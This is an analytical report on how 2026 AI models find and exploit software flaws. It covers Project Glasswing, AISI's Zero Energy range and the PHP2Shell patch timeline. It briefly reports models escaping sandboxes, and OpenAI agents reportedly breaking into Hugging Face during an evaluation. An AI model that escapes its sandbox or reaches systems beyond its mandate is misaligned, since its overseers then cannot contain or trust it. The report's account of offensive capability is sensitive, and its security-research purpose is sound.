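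Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project's verified flaws totaled at least 129,000 by October.

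These totals don't show how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free usage, so people were searching much harder. If a new model finds twice as many flaws per dollar and its users spend five times as much, the count rises tenfold, and most of the rise comes from the spending. The same doubt applies to Mozilla's comparison, since Anthropic's account doesn't include the cost of either search.

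Epoch AI found signs that earlier models were already good at this. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence if the models saw only the relevant code, because most of the work of finding flaws in a large program is working out where to look.

The other sign comes from curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found there. Curl is an unusually demanding test because few programs have had several AI scanners run over them.

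The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further than Epoch AI. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he accepts that Anthropic's Mythos finds many flaws, some of them dangerous, but rejects the idea that it finds them better than other models do. If he is right, defenders have more reason to worry, because attackers can get the other models more easily.

Later models have probably improved on Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported better vulnerability discovery when it released Mythos 5.2 in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

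### Which findings matter

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real and 1,094 (62%) to be as serious as the model had rated them.

In the browser-extension experiment of 2025, by contrast, only 19 of 54 reports were correct. The comparison is rough because the software was different. At the 2025 rate, someone had to check almost three reports to find one real flaw, while at the 2026 rate about ten of every eleven reports are correct. Epoch AI considers this improvement the clearest practical gain in discovery. It thinks Mythos Preview makes fewer false reports partly because it can often write an exploit, which proves that the flaw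 is real.

The model is less reliable at judging severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Part of this gap probably comes from how Anthropic chose which flaws to report. In May, Mythos Preview had rated only 27% of all its findings high or critical, so the sample favours flaws that the model rated as serious and will include many that it overrated.

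The maintainers' ratings may also be too low for some purposes. A maintainer normally rates one flaw at a time, but two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. Tarnbrook's label-printing account also looked unimportant when judged on its own.

Far fewer of the open-source flaws have been fixed than found, but published figures for the share fixed differ by a factor of more than 20. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. His September analysis used Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source findings, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the same ledger two months later. Anthropic's own figures at the end of November, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More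 Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), show a much higher share fixed.

| Date in 2026 | What the total covers | Total | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| September | All open-source findings | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | All open-source findings | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| 30 November | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

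The low shares are based on a total that includes thousands of findings not yet reported to any maintainer. In September, fewer than 10% of findings had reached a maintainer. The counts of fixes also disagree. Garrity had already noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found it partly justified and partly based on a reading that the figures don't support. He adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products never appear in the ledger.

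A low share of fixes is weak evidence that the flaws aren't real. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Companies that used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In its stronger objection, VulnCheck questions how Anthropic can report that 94.2% of its findings are real when it has withdrawn 419 and marked 1,654 as duplicates. The duplicates don't refute the figure, because a duplicate may still be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Better evidence against the figure comes from curl, whose maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic's reviewers may count an error as a flaw even though it is harmless when the program is used as intended, and the maintainers usually know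 that use better.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

The evidence of a sudden improvement is much better for exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

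Some observers had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, making it hard to tell which was better.

Anthropic was also most worried about exploit development. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine the blocks into a complete attack. Earlier models seldom got as far as running their own code on the target.

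*GPT-6 Astra Security Implications* (Howroyd, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws on which Mythos Preview scored 17% in May. ExploitGym's researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can give an attacker control. If the true figure is 65%, GPT-6 Astra exploited about two-thirds of the exploitable flaws and Mythos Preview about a quarter. This comparison assumes that both models had similar time and tools. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and leaves the standard defences on.

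### Tests on flaws that really were unknown

Most benchmarks use old flaws because their designers need to know the right answer. CyberGym, for instance, contains 1,507 historical flaws. The model receives a description of each one and has to produce an input that crashes the program, so the test measures whether it can reproduce a flaw rather than find one. The best models already score close to the maximum.

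Some tests withhold the description of the flaw. One gives the model only the code of 405 programs that thieves exploited on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw Anthropic tried it on. But many of these thefts were public knowledge, so a model may have read about them in training. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models.

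Testers can avoid the problem by pointing a model at the latest version of real software and checking whether anything it finds is new. The security company Irregular does this in a test called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found an unknown memory error in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. The flaw affected several versions of the database, including the newest. An attacker would have needed network access to the database. Many owners block that access, but Tarnbrook's contractor left a database open by mistake.

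In OpenAI's tests of how often GPT-6 Astra could run code on a target, the model found two previously unknown flaws and used both in one exploit, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Expert testers also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

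These numbers are small, and companies tend to publish successes. The published results don't include how many targets the model failed on or what each attempt cost. But each new flaw found is better evidence of discovery than a high score on old flaws, because the model could not have copied the answer from a public report.

### Zero Energy

An agent that can write an exploit may still fail at the rest of an intrusion. In June, Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on short hacking puzzles but finished 29% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test, which requires a complete attack. Its successor, Mythos 5, finished 37%. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that in the spring AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The Last Ones, the range that the model completed in April, was weakly defended and had a planted attack route.

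AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, to test whether a model could find an attack route that nobody had planted (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated machine for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its computers.

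The models started with a connection to the network but no password. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That time made the headlines, but a typical run took nearly three times as long.

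Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker, who can retry a failed attempt for another $168.

At $60 an hour, the rate for professionals in the university study, $168 would buy less than three hours of work. It is also much less than the roughly $1,300 that brokers charge for an administrator's account at a real company. The models began with better access than an outsider would have, so a criminal might first have to buy an ordinary account for about $700, bringing the total to $868. This comparison is rough, because a real network may be much harder or much easier to attack than the range.

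AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it the first time it was used. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that when some coverage set the model's five hours against the builders' five months, it was comparing passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would need human attackers to attempt the same range.

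### What the test left out

AISI ran the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security teams.

The range also had no security team to read the alerts from its automated protection or cut off a machine. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, so a team as quick as the water utility's would have had many chances to interrupt it. But AISI didn't test the models' ability to avoid detection, so it is unknown whether such a team would have noticed the agent.

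The technical defences had gaps too. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The computers also had no updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company that installed updates promptly and used every protection would have been a harder target.

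The range differed from a real company in other ways, some of which made it easier to attack and some harder. It was small and had no cloud services, so the models had less to explore. But it had no staff to deceive and no forgotten servers, so it lacked many of the weaknesses that let attackers into real networks in 2026. Because the builders had tried to remove the easy ways in, Zero Energy is a good test of whether a model can succeed without them.

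The most awkward limitation is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI considers that the models in effect started with a foothold in the network, even though they had no login. The next version of the range will test getting into the network and moving around inside it separately.

The mistake can't explain the whole result, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt on the same range. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, but the shortcut didn't make the task easy. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have helped the models.

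### New flaws, new combinations or both?

The route through Zero Energy meets the definition of a novel attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that the models identified attack paths that nobody had deliberately placed there. The route still depended partly on an ordinary failure, a misconfigured router. Specialists had months to plan the network and good reason to check it, but they did not notice the misconfiguration before the test. A company like Tarnbrook is unlikely to be better at catching such mistakes.

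The methods also seem to have been partly new. AISI says both models did "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen earlier models do this in its ranges, but human experts may already have used the same methods.

It is not public whether the models also found new flaws in the commercial software on the range. OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" rating covers either exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems or new attack strategies against hardened targets. AISI connects its results to the second, which suggests that the models found no new flaws. But this is weak evidence, because a responsible tester would not disclose an unpatched flaw until the maker had fixed it.

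The missing updates complicate the question further. Suppose a model found, on its own, a flaw that the maker had patched in October. The model had no internet access and couldn't have looked up the announcement, so it would have made a real discovery. But for a company missing the same updates, this would have been a known flaw that it was late to patch. The same run could therefore be evidence of both a novel ability and an ordinary security failure.

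### Do agents only repeat known attacks?

The best models no longer only repeat known attacks. Even if every weakness in Zero Energy turns out to have been known, two models combined them into a route that its designers had missed, in all 23 completed runs. The database error that GPT-6 Astra found and the one that Cairn's agents used against two universities were individual flaws that nobody had known about.

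Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new class of vulnerability among its findings. Agents, like people, may mostly find new examples of old mistakes. This helps software developers, who can design their programs to prevent a whole class of mistake, much more than it helps users.

An agent with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra could often break into a company with forgotten keys and weak passwords without discovering any new flaws. It would need to discover them to attack organisations that had already fixed the easy weaknesses. Until now, those organisations could most reasonably assume that an automated attacker would move on to another target.

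## How quickly do new flaws reach attackers?

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the software's maker has released a patch, and often within days afterwards. Organisations are much slower to respond, taking a median of 43 days in Verizon's latest data to repair flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Once a patch is available, a zero-day becomes an ordinary unpatched weakness, so how quickly attackers and organisations act affects how many break-ins count as novel exploits and how many as ordinary security failures.

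### From discovery to repair

Suppose a programmer has made a mistake in the remote-login software used by Tarnbrook, the invented haulage company. Years may pass before anyone notices. If an honest researcher notices first, they will normally tell the maker in private, and both will keep the details secret until a patch is ready. This is called *coordinated disclosure*, and the period of secrecy is an *embargo*. The maker then releases the patch and publishes the flaw, often on the same day. Attackers can learn from the patch which part of the program needed fixing. Tarnbrook is safe from this flaw only when it has patched every affected machine.

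If an attacker notices the flaw first, they exploit it before anyone reports it. The maker may learn of the flaw only when someone investigates a break-in.

AI can shorten each interval, sometimes for both sides at once:

| Interval | Possible help to defenders | Possible help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| From mistake to discovery | Makers can search their own code | Attackers can search the same code if it is public |
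| From private report to patch | Models can draft and test a fix | Someone else may find the flaw during the embargo |
| From disclosure to exploitation | Models can work out which machines are affected | Models can turn a published flaw into a working exploit |
| From patch to repair | Agents can test updates and look for missed machines | Agents can find unrepaired machines sooner |

AI will probably help owners least with the repair itself. An agent could test an update for Tarnbrook overnight, but the company would still have to stop dispatch for an afternoon to install it.

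Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, before the models of 2026 existed. The agency put the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at days and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it. It expected AI to help some owners and developers too, but predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't.

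### Why the average time to exploit is negative

Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell to minus seven days in its 2025 investigations, according to *Announcing M-Trends 2026*, a post on Google's security forum (ilantz, 2026). The time is measured from the day the maker releases a patch, so minus seven means that exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch.

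A few attacks long before the patch can make the mean negative even if most come after it. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, eight of them ten days after the patch and two of them 75 days before it. The mean is then seven days before the patch, while the median is ten days after it. Mandiant's estimate therefore fits well with the finding that attackers used 29% of KEV flaws before public disclosure, but the mean alone can't show whether most exploited flaws were zero-days.

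The mean also covers only exploited flaws. The public register held more than 351,000 vulnerabilities in May 2026, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), while the KEV catalogue had 1,526 in February, or about 0.4% as many. The catalogue is incomplete, but attackers probably never exploit most published flaws, so most have no time-to-exploit figure.

For the exploited minority, the true mean could be lower than the estimate. Mandiant found spies who had stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90. An investigator who arrives after a year may find an intruder but no record of when or how they got in. A patch doesn't remove such an intruder either. If someone had used the flaw at Tarnbrook in February and set up a second way in, installing the patch in March would have closed only the first.

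### Repairs are getting slower

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws in Verizon's data, a smaller share than the year before. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

The 58% is hard to interpret. A partial repair can be the best that a competent team could manage, because an update may conflict with an old system, but it may also leave an attacker plenty of opportunity. If Tarnbrook patches 19 of its 20 servers, an agent that tries all 20 can still get in through the unpatched one.

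The share of full repairs may have fallen because security teams had nearly 50% more KEV flaws to deal with, not because they became less diligent. A team that repairs 40 of 100 flaws one year and 40 of 150 the next has done the same amount of work, but its share has dropped from 40% to 27%. It may have worked harder if the additional flaws were in systems that are difficult to update. In Tenable's own analysis of KEV flaws over the same period, more than half of the affected machines remained unrepaired in nearly every product category, and software development tools had the highest unrepaired share.

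Verizon's researchers think this difficulty in keeping up explains the rise in exploitation better than AI does, CPO Magazine reports. The dates partly support them. The data end in October 2025, so the models of 2026 can't have caused the rise, but the weaker models that some attackers already had could have contributed. The dates also don't show how much of the rise came from slow patching and how much from Verizon's change in data collection.

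A simple calculation also suggests that slow repair adds more to exposure than fast attacks do. If attackers start exploiting a flaw five days after disclosure and its owner repairs it after 32, the owner is exposed for 27 days. Repairing it after 43 days instead adds 11 days of exposure, for a total of 38. If AI then cuts the attackers' preparation from five days to one, exposure rises by only four days, to 42, and attackers can gain at most one more day. But this calculation leaves out the number of attackers. Agents could let many more people exploit the flaw during the same 42 days, and that increase would not show up in Verizon's repair times.

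Matthew Hartman of the Merlin Group, a technology company, drew a different conclusion from the same report. He told CPO Magazine it confirmed that AI had cut the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from months to hours. That may be true of some flaws in 2026, but breach records from 2025 can't confirm it.

### Zero-days developed with AI

Attackers have used zero-days developed with AI, although few cases are public. In May 2026, Google announced the first one its threat researchers identified, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the plan.

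The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). An attacker who bypasses the second factor normally still needs the password, so the criminals would probably also have needed stolen or guessed passwords. An organisation whose passwords had not leaked might have been safe without a patch.

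The public evidence that AI helped to develop the exploit is limited. Google "believes" that it did, but did not identify the model and doubts that the criminals used its own model, Gemini. Google therefore probably had no record of their exchanges with a model and inferred AI's role from the exploit or other traces they left. Such traces are better evidence that a model wrote the code than that a model found the flaw, because a person could find a flaw alone and then ask a chatbot to write the exploit.

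Amazon's records of the September attacks on two East Asian universities are stronger evidence because they include the agents' output, which shows the agents finding and using the flaw in MONAI Label. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, reportedly using two zero-days.

The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes the developer of the exploit in Google's case as a criminal. In 2025 the NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, and most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. One group doesn't show that such work has become easy for criminals, but states are no longer the only ones doing it.

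### The PHP flaws

*PHP2Shell*, a pair of critical vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP, is the best-documented recent example of a flaw's full life cycle. The flaws could let an outsider take over a server without logging in. About 70% of websites run on PHP, so a reliable exploit would have had an enormous number of possible targets.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers had noticed worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem long before the public did. In August 2026, the security firms Calif and Wiz audited PHP with Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon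 says*, reports that the audit used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. AI's main contribution was therefore to turn a supposedly harmless mistake into an exploit, which is also the step where Mythos Preview had improved most over earlier models.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, planned to publish patches on 21 October, after large web hosts had received them privately, but the plan narrowly failed.

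| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | The audit shows that attackers could exploit the flaws |
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit them on an Amazon decoy |
| 20 October | A forum user leaks some of the details |
| 21 October | The PHP Foundation releases emergency patches |
| 25 October | A security firm observes an attack on 25 servers |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalogue |
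| Early November | Nearly 30 million servers still lack the update |

After the leak, French public bodies, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could patch them, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). The harm therefore began before any confirmed break-in, because visitors could not use the sites while they were offline.

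Amazon discovered the 17 October attempt only because it runs *honeypots*, decoy machines that let defenders watch attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the exploit. Whittaker suggests that the attacker either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Theft is plausible because the embargo involved several companies, and it would mean that the audit gave the attacker details they would otherwise have lacked. If the attacker found the flaws independently, the auditors had found the danger only just in time, and a longer embargo would have made matters worse.

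The number of attempted attacks rose quickly once the patches were out. Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the operators of a Mirai botnet had joined in by 23 October. Mirai is an old family of malware that hijacks poorly secured devices, so its operators' involvement is a good sign that a flaw has reached ordinary criminals.

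Very few attempts seem to have worked. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attempts by 22 October. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. The makers of a popular security add-on for WordPress, a program for building websites, found no confirmed compromises among more than five million sites they protect.

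Attackers succeeded against decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks by 26 October. He had set up his machines to make the attack easy, so his results show that exploits worked but not that they worked reliably elsewhere. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts against the company's own sensors in the week after the patches and two confirmed successes, both from the same address. Many of the sensors may not have run a vulnerable version, so these figures don't give a success rate for real websites. Still, a count of attempts is clearly weak evidence of how many machines attackers have taken over.

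### What happened after the alarm

On 26 October there was still no public report of the PHP flaws being used in a successful attack on a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking them to one such attack, on a European government agency. Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described an attack on 25 October. The Israeli security firm Dream found that a suspected Chinese group had taken full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three were in a US government-affiliated environment, from which the attacker extracted credentials. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number of compromised firewalls as 24.

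Dream thinks the attacker had help from AI. It found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on the attacker's systems, along with a security tool connected to Chinese language models. Nearly 40 scripts also had structure and comments that looked AI-generated. This is good evidence that the attacker used AI to write software, but it doesn't show that agents chose the targets or ran the attack on their own. The exploit was customized for one type of firewall and wasn't a copy of any known public exploit.

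The case is hard to assign to either route. PHP's patches had been out for four days, which suggests a known flaw. But the firewalls ran a version of PHP that no longer receives official fixes, and their owners would normally have depended on the firewall's manufacturer for an update. Dream did not name the manufacturer. If the manufacturer had no update ready on 25 October, the victims had nothing to install, and the attack counts as a zero-day attack under the definitions used here. If an update was ready, the attack belongs to the commodity route. The firewalls' management pages were open to the internet, as in the campaign against more than 600 firewalls early in 2026. Closing off those pages could have protected the owners without a patch.

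The case also shows how much the time to exploit depends on what counts as exploitation. For the same pair of PHP flaws, it was minus four days if the first attempt counts and plus four if only a confirmed break-in does. The second figure could change if an earlier victim comes forward.

Nearly 30 million servers still lacked the patches two weeks after their release, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Kaspersky sells security software and has an interest in the problem looking large, but even a third of that number would mean very many potential victims. Many owners will find the repair difficult because the PHP Foundation offers no official fix for versions before 8.2. They must move to a newer version, which can break a website built for the old one.

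On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Attackers had compromised far fewer machines than many experts had feared. The alarm may be part of the reason, because it led owners to patch quickly or disconnect their sites. The largest hosts also had fixes before the public did. Whittaker credits both this preparation and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck may not last, because Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, says his company has an unreleased exploit that works against ordinary configurations under normal load. If he is right, the flaws were hard to exploit because doing so took skill and time, and AI can reduce the need for both.

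### The patch wave

The PHP patches are an example of what Britain's NCSC predicted in May 2026. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all kinds of software (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*). Software makers have for decades put off fixing old or insecure code, known as *technical debt*. Whitehouse's reasoning is that AI can find these flaws much faster than people did, so makers will have to fix in a short time what they could previously have spread over years. Computer Weekly quotes him calling this a "forced correction".

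Efforts to fix software before attackers can exploit it can cause such a wave. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* notes that software makers had early access to restricted models so that they could fix their products before attackers got similar tools. Each fix protects the customers who install it but also reveals to attackers a flaw in machines that don't have it yet. Finding more flaws therefore makes software safer in the long run, but in the meantime it leaves organisations that are slow to install fixes with more known flaws.

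Patching delays can grow even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose Tarnbrook can install 40 patches a month and used to receive 40. If it starts receiving 60, its backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 120 after six months. A new patch at the end of the queue then waits three months. Tarnbrook can reduce the danger by installing the most urgent patches first, but only if it can identify them.

The makers have a similar problem, because bug reports to the PHP Foundation have risen while the number of contributors has stayed about the same (Whittaker). More flaws in PHP came to light after the first two. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported one on 26 October that would not get an emergency patch, and early in November Kaspersky urged owners to install a second round of updates. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*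 (Arghire, 2026) reported a flaw that reopened a similar line of attack. An owner who installed every patch on 21 October and none afterwards would not have been safe for long.

The prediction has held up fairly well, since software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer. It is less clear that the surge will pass, as the word "wave" implies. One reason it might is that heavily checked programs eventually run short of flaws that a given model can find. Mythos Preview, for example, found only one real vulnerability in curl. But better models may find flaws that earlier ones missed, developers keep writing new code, and software that nobody maintains won't improve.

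### When a novel flaw becomes an ordinary one

Knowledge of a new flaw now spreads within hours, but the ability to exploit it can take much longer to spread. Attackers were trying the PHP flaws on a huge scale on the day of the patch. Five days later, Trail of Bits had its unreleased exploit, but watchTowr, another security firm, still saw no reliable, indiscriminate exploitation by attackers, SC Media UK reported. Botnets can start targeting a flaw almost at once, but it becomes a commodity weakness only when people without special skills can exploit it.

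AI could matter most for hard-to-exploit flaws like these. Suppose 1,000 companies run a vulnerable program, and half of them patch it at a steady pace over 43 days. If criminals take 43 days to develop a reliable exploit, 500 companies are still vulnerable when it's ready. If a model helps them develop it in four days, about 950 are. For an easy flaw that criminals could already exploit after five days, saving four days would expose fewer than 50 more companies. The best models' rapid progress on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, suggests that more of the hard flaws will become easy to exploit.

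Some novel flaws never become common problems. MONAI Label is a specialist medical tool, so the flaw that agents found in it could affect few organisations. Where a provider updates its customers' software automatically, a flaw may be fixed before most attackers have heard of it. By contrast, more groups began exploiting the 2025 SAP flaw after the patch was released.

If software is widely used and exposed to the internet, a new zero-day in it is very likely to become a flaw that many attackers can easily exploit on systems whose owners can't or don't update. Attackers still routinely try flaws from before 2024, and a website on an unsupported version of PHP could still be vulnerable to PHP2Shell in 2028.

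## Which route could cause the greatest harm?

Ordinary security failures probably cause more harm in an average year, but a new flaw in widely used software could let attackers into far more organisations at once. Both routes have led to disasters, and several of the most disruptive attacks so far began with a stolen password or a missing patch.

### An average year and a bad year

Expected harm is the average annual harm over many years, while worst-case harm is the damage in a very bad year. In an invented example, 2% of 10,000 organisations have a misconfiguration that attackers can reach. Attackers try 80% of these 200 organisations each year and succeed half the time, so they breach 80 a year.

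Suppose someone also finds a new flaw in a product that 10% of the organisations use. At the same rates, attackers try to breach 800 of the 1,000 users and succeed against 400. If such a flaw has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any year, it causes an average of 40 breaches a year. Misconfigurations therefore cause twice as many breaches on average, but in a year when a new flaw appears, it causes five times as many as misconfigurations do.

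The two risks would also produce very different breach statistics. If the 160 attempts on misconfigured organisations succeed or fail independently, fewer than one year in 1,000 will have more than 100 breaches. The new flaw causes either 400 breaches or none, and there is a 35% chance that it causes none in a decade, so ten years of statistics could make the novel route look harmless.

The ranking changes easily with the assumptions:

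| Change to the invented example | Misconfigurations: expected breaches | New flaw: expected breaches | New flaw: breaches in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 40 | 400 |
| The flaw has a one-in-five yearly chance | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| 30% of organisations use the product | 80 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Half of the users are protected in time | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| Attackers can reach three times as many misconfigurations | 240 | 40 | 400 |

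AI agents could increase the expected harm from either route. Better models may find new flaws more often, which would make the novel route more harmful. Agents also make it easy to attack every misconfigured organisation, but even if every attack succeeded, they would breach only the 200 that are misconfigured. To breach more, they would have to find weaknesses that earlier attackers had overlooked.

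The table also gives all victims equal weight. Suppose instead that a breach costs £1 million at most of the organisations but £2 billion at one of them, a payment company that the others depend on. If that company is as careless as the rest, its yearly chance of a breach is 0.8% through a misconfiguration and 0.4% through a new flaw, so the most expensive breach is twice as likely to start with an ordinary failure. If the company removes all its misconfigurations, its remaining risk comes entirely from the new flaw.

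### Four past disasters

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, criminals got into its network through an old remote-login account. The company's chief executive told the US Senate that they had the password and that the account didn't require multifactor authentication. The ransomware hit business computers, not the equipment that controls the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the US Justice Department later recovered.

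Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical bills, suffered a similar break-in in February 2024. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the intruders had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal without multifactor authentication. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble processing claims for weeks. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, not including the losses of doctors and hospitals who weren't paid.

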